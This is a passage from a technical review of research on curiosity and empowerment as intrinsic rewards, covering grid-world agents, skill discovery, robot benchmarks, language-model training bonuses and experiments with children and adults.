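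In worlds with all four kinds of room, the empowerment-seeking agent mostly stayed in places it already knew, usually the sink, because the sink is easy to fall into and the agent kept ending up there. When Gruaz and colleagues gave it the true transition probabilities but kept the reward the same, it spent most of its time in the source room, which has the most exits.

Salge and colleagues had warned that an uncertain model can have this effect. Gruaz and colleagues call their version "naive" empowerment because most earlier work gave agents an accurate model in advance. They conclude that it is a poor reward for exploration, but not that empowerment is useless for gaining control. The better result for empowerment in MultiRoom is compatible with this, because Massari's agent earned its bonus after individual actions that had an effect and did not use a world model to decide where to go,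 so a low estimate for an unfamiliar place couldn't keep it away.

### Lava, ice and the comfort of a corner

Exploration in these generated worlds is harmless. Fryderyk Mantiuk, Hanqi Zhou and Charley Wu added danger in *From Curiosity to Competence*. Their agent starts in a corner of a grid and must first get through a gap between walls and lava, which kills it. It can then reach a larger area by a long, reliable route or by a shortcut across ice, where it slips at random. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right.

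They compared five rewards: novelty, information gain, one-step empowerment, and the sum and product of the last two. The simpler of their two agents, which they call tabular, counts every transition and plans with those counts. They ran it for 10,000 steps in five random rounds with each reward. The agent seeking information gain discovered the most states, but it often slid off the ice into the lava. The agent seeking empowerment stayed at its starting point and never died. With the sum of the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had recognised it, and made more discoveries per death than with either reward alone.

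The empowerment-seeking agent stayed where it was because, once it had tried each action, it already had the highest score possible on the grid. Three actions can give at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment, and the agent has this much on any safe cell, even in a corner. Turning left, turning right and walking into a wall leave it facing left, facing right and exactly as before, which are three distinct results. It would have had no reason to leave even with a perfect map and an unlimited planning horizon, like the agent in Cannell's text world that has found the echo command.

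The curious agent's deaths also follow from its reward. A move on solid floor always has the same result, so the agent can learn it in one trial, but it needs many trials to estimate the odds of slipping on the ice. Each visit to the ice taught it a little more about those odds but also risked a fall into the lava.

The sum works because the two rewards matter at different times. At the start, the agent knows nothing about most of the grid, so it estimates low empowerment there, and information gain leads it to explore. The transitions it observes fill in the probabilities it uses to compute empowerment. As information gain runs out, the agent's preference for cells where it has control remains, now based on a realistic model. Mantiuk and colleagues had to supply both rewards because the agent with empowerment alone never collected the observations that would have corrected its estimates.

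The other agent, based on the DreamerV3 system, learns a compact description of the world from images. With empowerment as its only reward, it explored the whole corner room but did not get through the gap. Combining the rewards helped this agent too, but less than it helped the tabular agent.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained the Dreamer agent in four simpler kinds of world, which were either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or stochastic, and tested it in new layouts with only an external reward. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for deterministic worlds, and empowerment for stochastic ones. The sum and the product of the two rewards generally did at least as well as either alone.

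In deterministic worlds, the empowerment-seeking agent settled far from walls and lava, where many paths were open to it. In stochastic worlds, where obstacles appeared or moved at random, standing still no longer preserved its control, so it kept moving. The effect of empowerment on exploration thus depended on whether the agent could keep its options open while standing still.

Information gain did worst in the harmless stochastic worlds, where the agent became absorbed in randomly moving walls and seldom reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues take this as a sign that information gain often fails to separate learnable from unlearnable uncertainty in practice. A more specific explanation is that their Dreamer agent measures the divergence between its belief about the present state before and after it sees the new image, which reflects what it learned about what just happened rather than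 about how the world works. Like surprise, this reward would continue for every toss of a coin that the agent knows is fair. The result is therefore evidence against this substitute for information gain rather than against information gain itself.

### Control, preference and variety in known worlds

Kiefer's argument about active inference, empowerment and maximum occupancy cites a simulation study comparing all three, Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz's *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023). The study used a grid world and a cartpole, a pole hinged to a cart that the agent pushes left or right. Agents following empowerment or active inference stayed within a small set of states and actions. The maximum-occupancy agent kept varying its behaviour and made the pole swing in a way that resembled dancing.

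In the journal version of the maximum-occupancy work, the empowerment agent on the grid scores each state by its five-step empowerment and prefers the middle of a room, from which it can reach the most places. It must also refill its energy store, so it repeatedly walks to the food when the store runs low and then returns to the middle. On the cartpole, the agent uses three-step empowerment and holds the pole upright, because a small push from there can send the pole either way.

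The active inference agent had little opportunity to show curiosity, because it could observe the full state in both worlds and so had no hidden state to seek information about. Only its preference for certain outcomes remained, and Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz note that the principle then amounts to maximising reward in certain cases. By contrast, the rat in the simulation by Friston's group explored a maze without knowing where the shocks were. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz thus compare drives for control, preferred states and variety, but none of their agents is rewarded for learning.

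Still, the maximum-occupancy agent is useful here because it plans far ahead and treats food as a means to keep moving. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) put it in a world of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Every step uses one unit of energy, and an agent with no energy can never move again. In this test, the agent earned reward only for the variety of its actions, not for eating.

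Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran 50 episodes of 50,000 steps each. The maximum-occupancy agent visited every location unless the food supplied too little energy. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one food source most of the time, and an agent moving at random soon died. When the maximum-occupancy agent was low on energy, it stopped varying its behaviour and walked almost directly to the food, because it needed energy to keep varying its actions later.

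In another test, moves in one room had random results, and the agent also earned reward for unpredictable transitions. An agent that discounted future reward strongly enough was drawn to that room, but one that gave more weight to the future avoided the room, where it could not reliably get to food. Rewarding unpredictable transitions thus led the agent to prefer places it could control, provided that it looked far enough ahead.

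Of these simulations, this one comes closest to the argument from curiosity to control. But the agent earned its reward from randomness it already understood, so it was not trying to learn, and it sought the ability to reach food rather than empowerment in general. It also planned with the true transition probabilities, so it did not have to predict what it would learn by exploring.

### Planning with a model that stays the same

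The agents of Gruaz and colleagues do have to learn, and they are not short-sighted. They discount the future so slowly that a reward 50 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. The limitation is in what they plan with. They give each action the value

Q(s,a) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. P̂ and R are the probabilities and intrinsic rewards as the agent estimates them today. It revises both after every step, but its plan treats them as fixed for the rest of time. The tabular agent on the lava grid plans in the same way.

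An agent like this can't pursue knowledge as a means to control. In the earlier choice between a familiar panel of four buttons and a new one of eight, the agent's current model gives the new panel 0 bits of empowerment, which the agent assumes will never change. So it chooses the familiar panel at any planning horizon, while an agent that predicted its own learning would choose the new one if it had enough time. The poor exploration of empowerment-seeking agents is to be expected without this foresight, so it isn't evidence of what an agent with foresight would do.

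Curious agents of this design make the reverse mistake. Before first pulling the lever that lights a red or green lamp, the agent expects 1 bit of information, and its plan counts that bit again for every later pull. Even if it knew that the key opens a room with eight such levers, it would see no advantage in the key, because it expects to keep learning from a single lever indefinitely. It would discover its mistake after the first pull, but the choice between the lever and the key may be permanent. A curious agent's main reason to acquire the means of learning elsewhere is that learning here will end, and such a plan doesn't represent that fact.

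The lava grid also removes a curious agent's reason to protect itself. Mantiuk and colleagues count many deaths within a single run, so an agent that dies starts again, presumably with its model intact, and only has to walk back from the corner. The argument that a learner will value its own survival assumes that death ends learning, so it doesn't apply to an agent that restarts this way.

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz's empowerment agent has a different limitation. In a poster about the same comparison, Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz explain that the usual planning equation requires a sum of single-step rewards, and empowerment over several steps does not break down into one. Their agent therefore just moves to whichever accessible state has the highest empowerment. A designer can get around this by treating each state's empowerment as an ordinary reward and adding up these rewards,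 as Gruaz and colleagues do, but the agent then needs to forecast how its estimates will change.

A test of whether either drive leads to the other would need an agent that includes its own future beliefs in its plans, in a world where death is final. The world would also need places where exploring raises empowerment above what the agent can get at home, and tools that provide no information until several steps after the agent fetches them. None of these studies combines those features. Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with the number of things the agent might observe, but a panel of eight buttons or a room of eight levers would be small enough.

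## Trained skills, robots and language models

Empowerment is easy to calculate in a world of 100 states. A robot with a camera faces more possible images and movements than anyone could list, so its designers have to train neural networks to estimate how much control it has. They often do this through skill discovery, in which an agent without a task learns a set of behaviours that lead to different places. Exploration would clearly help such an agent, since it can't learn to reach places it has never found. In early experiments, though, the agent mostly stayed near its starting point, and the methods that got it to go farther usually added something to the reward.

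### Skills as a measure of control

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a label, z, at random from a fixed set, say the numbers 1 to 10, and keeps it until the episode ends. The label is an input to the policy, so the agent can behave in ten different ways, each of which counts as a skill. A second network, the classifier, looks at the states the agent reaches and guesses the label. The agent's reward is

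r = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability the classifier gives to the true label after seeing state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label, which is 1/10. If the classifier is certain and right, the agent earns log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If it gives all ten labels equal probability, the agent earns 0, and if it gives the true label only a 1% chance, the agent loses 3.32 bits.

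The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the state, so it estimates realized empowerment, with whole skills in place of single actions. An average of 3 bits means that the classifier can distinguish about 2³ = 8 behaviours. In variational intrinsic control, an early method, the classifier identifies a skill from its final state, while in DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") it does so from every state along the way.

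### Why the reward keeps the agent at home

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, worked out what this reward pays for a state that the agent has never visited. With ten skills, the process runs as follows:

1. The untrained policy moves more or less at random, so the agent sees only states near its starting point.
2. The classifier trains on those states and learns, for instance, that label 3 usually means the left-hand wall.
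3. While following label 3, the agent happens to wander through a doorway.
4. The classifier has no data from the next room, so it gives every label a probability of 1/10 and the agent earns 0 bits. At the left-hand wall, it could have earned 3.32.
5. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to use the doorway, and the classifier never gets the data it would need to recognise skills on the other side.

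Campos and colleagues tested this in mazes where the agent knows its position but can't see the walls. In a 10-by-10 maze with narrow passages, two standard methods learned ten skills that mostly ended in different parts of the first room. Together, the skills covered no more of the maze than an untrained network did.

The classifier's uncertainty about unvisited areas only partly explains why the agent doesn't explore them. Campos and colleagues plotted what one trained classifier had learned and found that it had divided the maze into separate regions that extended into areas no skill had visited, rather than guessing evenly there. A skill could collect its full reward by moving into the nearest part of its own region. Ten skills fit into one room, and once the classifier can tell them apart, the reward is at its maximum and the agent gains nothing by leaving.

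Campos and colleagues point out that an agent seeking the most control should head for states where it expects to have the most control after learning. The skill reward reflects only what the classifier can currently recognise, so an agent trained on it has the same lack of foresight as the simpler empowerment-seeking agents.

The proposed remedy has three stages. The agent first collects states from as much of the maze as it can. A network then sorts these states into ten groups, one per label. Finally, the agent learns to reach the group that matches its label. Its reward no longer depends on which states it has been visiting.

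In a 5-by-5 maze where the older methods never reached the right-hand side, the agent gathered the states itself using a curiosity-like bonus, and its skills covered the whole maze. In the 10-by-10 maze, the bonus failed as well, so Campos and colleagues had to supply the states from an oracle, a program that knows which positions are valid. The control objective produced good skills in both mazes, but only after the agent had explored using a separate reward or the researchers had supplied the states.

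### A bonus for what the classifier has yet to learn

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, kept the skill reward and added a bonus for states about which the classifier still has something to learn. A classifier can be unsure because two skills really do lead to the same place, in which case more data won't help, or because the place is new. To separate these cases, Strouse and colleagues trained several classifiers from different random starts and rewarded the agent when they disagreed:

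bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose there are two classifiers and two skills. At a familiar spot that both skills pass through, each classifier gives both labels a probability of one half, so the bonus is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In a new place, one classifier may give label 1 a probability of one, while the other gives label 2 a probability of one. Their average is still one half for each label, but each classifier's own prediction has zero entropy, so the bonus is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The formula measures information gain about the classifier, and so about how the agent's own skills relate to the states they reach. Like the reward for empowerment gain, it is a form of curiosity restricted to the agent's own influence.

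Strouse and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, where an agent with 20 steps could reach at most 103 different end states. They provided 128 labels, so the agent couldn't reach its maximum reward by filling up one room. Without the bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the room they started in. With it, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many, with around 90 in the best runs. A simple bonus for rarely visited end states worked about as well. (These averages leave out the worse half of the 20 runs for each method.)

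On 57 Atari games, the disagreement bonus again increased the number of skills, and agents saw more of each game where Strouse and colleagues could measure coverage. Random network distillation (RND), a widely used curiosity reward, did not help. It rewards an agent for reaching states where one network fails to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network, so it is unrelated to the agent's skills. Increasing its weight eventually interfered with skill learning, and the best weight was close to zero.

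These experiments support Cannell's premise that learning brings control. In the four rooms, agents rewarded only for control learned fewer than 30 skills, which is less than 4.9 bits on the control objective. Agents with the curiosity bonus learned 90 skills, or 6.5 bits, so they did better on the control objective too. The agents rewarded only for control did not find the higher score available in the next room.

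### Three kinds of reward on the same robots

In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) compared eight intrinsic rewards on simulated robots, using the same learning algorithm for all eight. Each agent first trained for up to 2 million steps on only its intrinsic reward. It then had 100,000 steps to learn a task such as walking, jumping or reaching for a target. The comparison covered 12 tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, with ten runs for every combination.

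Laskin and colleagues sorted the rewards into three groups. Knowledge-based rewards, including RND, increase with prediction error or with disagreement among predictors. Data-based rewards increase when the agent visits a wider variety of states, which is close to rewarding novelty. Competence-based rewards increase when the agent's skills are easier to tell apart.

The competence-based rewards did worst as a group. The best methods overall reached 40–70% of the score of an agent that had trained on the task itself for 2 million steps. When agents received exact coordinates instead of images, most forms of preparation worked little better than none. In half of the 18 comparisons, longer preparation either didn't help or made the agent worse.

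The scores for individual tasks are less one-sided. APT, a data-based method, rewards an agent for spreading out. APS adds a skill reward to this, and Laskin and colleagues count it as competence-based. After 100,000 steps of preparation with coordinates, APS had the highest average on eight of the 12 tasks. The table gives the average task reward for four of them, including one where APS did not lead.

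| Task | No preparation | RND | APT (spread) | DIAYN (skills) | APS (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, walk | 229 | 229 | 173 | 193 | 664 |
| Four-legged robot, jump | 236 | 383 | 334 | 267 | 589 |
| Walker, run | 325 | 437 | 424 | 259 | 428 |
| Arm, reach top right | 94 | 168 | 175 | 59 | 186 |

The advantage did not always last. After 2 million steps, APS had fallen to 81 on the reaching task, below an agent with no preparation, and DIAYN to 19. RND, by contrast, rose to 826 on the walking task.

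Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill methods did poorly because they had too few skills. DIAYN had 16 labels, so its reward could never exceed 4 bits, and a robot can reach that maximum with 16 distinguishable postures while lying on the floor. This problem did not show up in earlier tests because they ended an episode when the robot fell over, which indirectly taught it to stay upright.

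The benchmark measures how quickly an agent adapts to a task, not how much it has seen or learned about its world. Its results are therefore better evidence of which reward is useful in training than of whether an agent driven by curiosity behaves as if it were driven by empowerment, or the reverse.

### What later methods changed

Later work reversed the ranking but did not settle the question. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) reports a normalised score of 77.37% on the benchmark's coordinate version, well above the pure exploration methods, but its method also rewards exploration. CIC, another leading method, learns its description of the world partly by matching skills to behaviour. However, *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) reports that CIC scored best when its reward contained only the term for spreading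 out, and therefore classes it as data-based. *AMPED* (2025) treats exploration and diverse skills as separate aims that a designer has to balance.

Another repair changes how the agent's skills must differ. Suppose one agent has four skills that each stop in a different cell beside the start, and another has four that each stop in a different corner of a large maze. Both score log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because mutual information does not depend on distance. *METRA* (2023) therefore rewards skills for ending far apart, with distance based on the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first such method to learn locomotion from camera images. Its agent explores without a separate curiosity bonus, but this exploration comes from rewarding distance, which ordinary empowerment does not do.

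Even perfect training would not always make these objectives lead to exploration. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) calculated the best possible policies for several rewards instead of training agents. In their main example, an agent must choose permanently between two modes of a machine, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether an alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play leaves the display on and lets the agent change its digits by pressing buttons. Play gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment on every second step and inspection gives none, so every policy that maximises empowerment skips inspection.

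The example suits their argument because the agent can't affect the alarm, and the answer could never have given it any control. They found a similar result for DIAYN in a world of five states, where one possible first action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. In the best possible sets of skills, the agent takes this action at most half the time.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original goal of reaching states with high empowerment. Skill discovery alone improves what an agent can do from its starting point, but it doesn't move the agent to a better one. The paper therefore trains two policies. One practises skills, and its classifier estimates how many different futures the agent can bring about from each state. The other is rewarded with that estimate, so it moves the agent toward states with many options. In every episode, the second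 policy moves the agent to a state, and the agent then tries a skill there, which gives the classifier data from that state.

They tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 17 actions. They counted only the agent's influence on its inventory, to prevent it from seeking control over trivial things. They left out health because control over health would include the ability to damage it. Early in training, the agent learned to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

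The houses are relevant to the argument about means and ends because building one protects the agent's later control, even though it uses up materials and so does not directly increase what the agent can do with its inventory. Trial and error over many episodes can teach the agent that shelter is useful, so it did not have to foresee this benefit.

Training might teach an agent to investigate in the same way. Suppose someone randomly rewires two buttons and two lamps before every episode. An agent with a memory would gain control by pressing one button to find out the wiring, and training would reinforce the habit. Crafter is partly similar, since each episode has a new map and the agent sees only part of it, so it has to search for materials. Ji and colleagues compare their agent with two older empowerment methods rather than a curious agent, so their comparison can't show how much more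 the agent would search if it were also rewarded for learning.

Another way to avoid the problem is to give the agent some experience before it starts. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour and uses the estimate as an exploration bonus. This partly answers Schmidhuber's objection that empowerment gives an agent no reason to build a world model, but only because someone has already collected the data.

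### Joining the drives or setting them against each other

Some designers have looked for a single objective that produces both information-seeking and control-seeking behaviour. In *Information is Power* (2021), the agent sees only part of its surroundings, keeps a running belief about the rest, and earns reward for making the states it visits as predictable as possible. Looking around reduces its uncertainty about where things are, and intervening stops them from moving unpredictably. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four places, so the agent has 2 bits of uncertainty about its position. A glance reduces this to 0, but if the ball keeps rolling at random, the agent has to keep watching it or catch it.

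In this design, the agent seeks information and control to achieve predictability. Predictability is a different goal from curiosity or empowerment, because an agent that knows it is in a sealed, empty box already has it, with nothing to learn or control. The design therefore shows how seeking information and seeking control can both come from a third goal rather than from each other.

Fickinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, instead make the drives compete. Two policies take turns operating the same body. The exploring policy earns reward when observations are surprising, and the controlling policy earns it when they are predictable. As the controlling policy learns to make familiar places predictable, the exploring policy has to find new places that produce surprising observations. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions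 about the world, this competition maximises coverage of the world's underlying states. The designers supplied the reward for surprise that drives exploration, and the competition keeps that reward from running out in one place.

Designers of robot arms have a practical reason to use both drives. An arm that isn't touching anything has no influence over the objects on the table, so empowerment over those objects gives it no guidance until it happens to touch one. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, balance an empowerment reward against a curiosity reward. In their tests, agents trained with this combination learned manipulation tasks better than agents trained with other intrinsic rewards.

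*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) also uses skill discovery as the exploration bonus for a walking robot. But a person has to choose which differences between skills to reward. To get the robot to crawl, the designers rewarded it for varying its body height, because they already knew that crawling requires keeping the body low.

### Language-model agents

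A language model learns a great deal from its training text, so unlike an untrained agent, it can predict some of the effects of its actions from the start. Researchers have used both curiosity and empowerment with language models, usually for narrower purposes than in robots.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to evaluate agents rather than to train them. It estimates their realized empowerment, averaged over the situations they encounter, and proposes this as a proxy for general ability, because if rewards could lie anywhere, an agent with more influence over its future should collect more of them on average. This may help compare agents without writing a test for every task, but the agents it measures aren't pursuing empowerment.

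The same paper also defines the measure for individual actions, so researchers could use it to test part of the argument that curiosity derives from the pursuit of control. For example, if an agent reads a manual before using a tool, they could compare its influence over later events with and without the reading. Greater influence after reading would show that the information had increased the agent's control. To show that the agent read the manual in order to gain control, they would also have to train it for control alone.

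*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment rather than its own. The assistant uses a language model's uncertainty to find the points where the programmer might reasonably go in several directions, so it can write the routine lines before such a point and stop there. Unlike a curious agent, which is rewarded for resolving uncertainty, the assistant leaves these decisions to the programmer. The design is close to Cannell's proposal that AI systems should empower people, and it doesn't require the assistant to seek control or knowledge for itself.

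Curiosity bonuses appear mainly in training for reasoning, where a language model often receives a reward only if its final answer is correct. It must then find a long chain of correct steps before it learns anything, like a player of *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, lists rewards for novelty and curiosity among five ways to address this problem.

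The bonus in *CDE* (2025) is the model's surprise at its own answer:

B = −(1/T) Σ log₂ π(oₜ | question, answer so far)

T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave each token oₜ. If it gave every token a probability of 1/2, the bonus is 1 bit, and if 1/8, the bonus is 3 bits. Averaged over many answers, the bonus measures how varied the model's output is. It resembles the reward for varied actions in maximum occupancy more than any reward for learning, since the model can get it without learning anything.

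Because nonsense would earn the highest bonus, *CDE* caps the bonus at a fraction of the size of the task reward. If a wrong answer earns a task reward of 0, its bonus is also 0, so curiosity only helps to choose among correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly rewards a model for less probable reasoning steps, with a penalty to stop a few very improbable tokens from dominating. The model scores its own answers by comparing different lines of reasoning, and the bonus keeps those lines from becoming too alike.

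*Count Counts* (2025) rewards something closer to novelty by training a network to estimate how unfamiliar each step is. The method adds up the steps' uncertainties and takes the square root of the sum, so the bonus for 100 equally unfamiliar steps is ten times the bonus for one, rather than 100 times. Because a bonus at every step can lead the model to explore aimlessly, the method filters the bonus, for instance by ignoring any code the model writes in a mathematics task where it cannot run code.

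These bonuses supplement a task reward, and the models mostly write text in answer to a fixed question. The models have no tools to collect or places to reach, so the training offers little opportunity for curiosity to lead to seeking control.

*UpSkill* (2026) applies skill discovery to language models. The model receives a label along with the question and earns extra reward if its answers reveal which label it had. This is meant to make it more likely that at least one of several attempts is correct. Suppose one method of proof solves half of a set of problems and a second method solves the other half. A model that always uses the first method solves only half of them however often it tries, while one that switches method with the label solves each problem within two attempts. The model still needs a reward for being right, because four different wrong answers, one for each of four labels,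 also give 2 bits of information about the label.

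## Experiments with people

People come to a new game with years of experience, so unlike an untrained agent they can often guess what an object will be good for. Because researchers can't look up a person's reward in a program, they calculate which choices each drive would favour and check which calculation fits what people do. Gruaz and colleagues list different human experiments that fit each of five drives: novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and empowerment. They suggest that the best way to explore differs between experiments, so the drive that fits may differ too. The results also depend on how each study measures the drives.

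### Combining elements in Little Alchemy

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, and clay and life make a human. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of their 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players, who received no external reward.

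They compared two explanations of what players try next. The first is that players prefer elements they have seldom used, which the study calls uncertainty:

U = √( log T / (t + 1) )

T is the number of attempts so far, and t is the number of times the player has used the element. An element used three times scores half as much as an unused one, and a combination's score is the sum of its two elements' scores. By the definitions used here, this score is a measure of novelty.

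The second explanation is empowerment, which Brändle and colleagues measure by how many different elements the result of a combination can help to make. The human element can help to make 83 others, and the alien element can help to make one. This measure is close to the original formula for empowerment. If the player had every possible partner available and failure counted as one more outcome, the formula would give log₂ 84 = 6.39 bits for a human and 1 bit for an alien.

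Players don't know the full list of recipes, so Brändle's group approximated players' intuitions with neural networks trained on word meanings and part of the list. The group then compared each combination a player chose with a random one available to the player. A positive coefficient in the table means that players tended to choose combinations with a higher score.

The group also paid people $0.10 per discovery to play two smaller versions. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar names and pictures. Tiny Pixels had the same recipes but scrambled pictures and meaningless names.

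| Game | Players | Empowerment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | 29,493 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Tiny Alchemy | 97 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels | 98 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Part of the empowerment effect may come from a preference for combinations that work at all. When Brändle's group compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures with failures, empowerment scores from the true recipes had a coefficient of just 0.08, which was still statistically significant.

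The difference between the two smaller games supports the premise about foresight. People favoured empowering elements when they could guess from the names what an element such as a human or clay might lead to, but not when the names were uninformative. The preference for seldom-used elements was the same in both games, as one would expect if it were a separate drive. But Brändle and colleagues could not fully distinguish this preference from random choice, and players in both games were paid for discoveries.

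A more serious problem is that the empowerment score also counts future discoveries. A player who only wants to see new elements and thinks a few steps ahead should make the human too, because it leads to 83 of them, just as a curious agent fetches the key to a room with eight levers. The study therefore compares short-sighted curiosity with a measure that fits both empowerment and far-sighted curiosity. Players were also more likely to continue after making elements with high empowerment scores, which again fits both motives, since these elements leave more to find.

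An experiment could separate curiosity from empowerment by offering players a choice between an element whose 83 products they have already made and an element with a single unknown product. Players who want options should choose the first, while those who want discoveries should choose the second.

*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* compares children with adults in this game. It builds on earlier findings that children seek out uncertainty more than adults do, and investigates whether their different prior experience and assumptions affect how they explore. Prior experience matters here because a child who doesn't know what clay is good for is partly in the position of someone playing Tiny Pixels.

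### Play without instructions

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) analysed how 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played Crafter, the survival game in which an empowerment-seeking agent learned to build houses. The game lets players explore as well as make things. Participants learned what the controller buttons did but received no goal and saw no score, and each could play for up to 20 minutes. The study expanded a 2023 workshop paper by Du and colleagues that used the same game.

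The researchers calculated three quantities from each player's record:

- Entropy measured how varied the visited states were, where a state combined the object in front of the player, the inventory, and any gain in health, food, water or energy.
- Information gain gave credit for trying an action in a state, with less credit for each repetition. In base-2 logarithms, the first try is worth 1, the second 0.58 and the tenth 0.14.
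- Empowerment was the one-step capacity of each state, estimated from the results the player had seen and added up over all states.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment also scored significantly higher on measures of exploration based on achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools. Information gain showed no such relation. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can score high on information gain by trying many actions that do nothing.

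The calculations could also produce this difference. Information gain was an average per action, so it tends to fall as a player runs out of new things to try. Empowerment was a total, which can grow with every new state and every action whose effect the player discovers. Someone who explored for longer would therefore tend to have more achievements and more empowerment, but a lower average information gain, whatever their motive. This information gain is also based on a count of tried actions, not on how much the player's beliefs changed.

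Achievements in Crafter mark meaningful changes that the player can bring about, so using them to measure exploration inherently favours control. A player who spent 20 minutes watching the animals would score badly however much she learned. Experience from outside the game may also matter, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, a similar game.

Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment later. The timing alone doesn't show that players' motives changed, because estimated empowerment rises as a player learns what actions do. In the junction example, it rose even though the exits stayed the same.

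Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) used recordings of human play as a standard for artificial agents in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They trained or ran up to seven agents in each of four games, three from Atari plus Minecraft, which gave 26 pairs of agent and game. They shrank every screen to eight by eight pixels with four levels of brightness. They then measured an agent's similarity to people as the number of different screens that both had seen, divided by the number that either had seen.

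Matusch and colleagues also computed each agent's entropy over screens, its information gain about which screens follow which actions, and its realized one-step empowerment. The correlations with human similarity were 0.89 for entropy, 0.79 for information gain and 0.66 for empowerment, compared with 0.67 for the task reward. Entropy and information gain were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.95. Empowerment correlated less with the other two, at 0.66 and 0.55, and they take this as a sign that it measures a different part of behaviour.

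An agent that visits many screens will usually share more of them with people, so this measure of similarity favours entropy. The averages also depend on an agent that never presses a button. It scores almost nothing on human similarity, information gain and empowerment, which pulls their correlations upward. In the game *Seaquest*, the correlation between empowerment and human similarity is 0.44 across all seven agents. Recalculated from the published values without the idle agent, it is about −0.7. Neither figure is reliable with so few agents, but the difference shows how much one agent can change the result. The study also measured the drives only in agents, so it can't show what motivated the human players, whose instructions are unknown.

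### Causes as means of control

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, argues that learning about causes and gaining control are closely tied. She set out the idea in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024). *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, 2025) develops and tests it. The paper begins with the interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y, so a barometer needle doesn't cause the weather it predicts.

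Because a causal relation is something one could use to produce an effect, Yiu and colleagues conclude that an agent with an accurate causal model will necessarily be more empowered, and that gaining empowerment will improve its model. They think seeking empowerment could also make causal learning easier. A child can't compare every possible set of causes, but she can look for actions that make a difference and combine what she finds into a larger model.

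In one experiment from the 1970s, a ribbon connected a three-month-old's foot to a mobile, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies in experiments of this kind kept kicking or turning their heads even after they had mostly stopped looking at the result, apart from a brief glance to check that it still worked. They smiled when their actions caused the movement but not when it happened independently. Pleasure in control seems to explain this better than novelty or information gain, because the mobile was no longer new and its connection to the foot should soon have been familiar.

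A 2023 study found that babies alternate between kicking and lying still while they observe the mobile. Yiu and colleagues count this as seeking empowerment, but comparing what happens with and without an action is also a good way to gain information. At three months, the babies can hardly know how the knowledge will be useful, which is why Byrnes thought curiosity was innate.

Two-year-olds also learn causes from other people's actions. If they see a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, they will push the car themselves to get the light. If the car moves on its own, they look toward the light but don't try to produce it. At around four, children begin to work out from such events how to produce the effect themselves. These findings support Gopnik's view that causal understanding starts with action, but they also show that older children can learn causes they haven't seen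 anyone manipulate.

Yiu's group tested the idea with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, using three imaginary machines that turn one star into another. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot. The first machine always produced stars of the same size, the second produced stars that matched the size of the slot, and the third produced stars of random sizes. Only the second gives the user any empowerment, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

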